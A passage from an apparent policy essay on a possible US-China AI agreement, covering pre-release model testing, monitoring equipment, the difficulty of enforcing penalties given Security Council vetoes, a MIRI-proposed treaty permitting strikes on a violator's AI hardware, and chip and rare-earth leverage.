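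Scher and colleagues think their agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that governments lack the political will. The agreement goes far beyond anything Trump or Xi has discussed. American and Chinese officials could begin with a much smaller promise, such as testing every large model before release, and use it to try out the monitoring equipment while little depends on the result.

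Penalties would be difficult to impose even under a modest agreement. The United States and China can each veto any punishment in the UN Security Council, a problem Baruch tried to solve in 1946. The treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would instead let members act against a violator themselves, starting with sanctions and going as far as destroying its AI hardware. Threatening to destroy a nuclear power's hardware has all the weaknesses of deterrence by sabotage.

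A less dangerous penalty is to take away something the other side values. China could restrict the rare earths that American manufacturers need, and the United States could cut off chips. But a threat to cut off chips deters only a country that still gets them. Each new control, including the one that took effect while Trump was in Shenzhen, leaves the United States with less to withhold.
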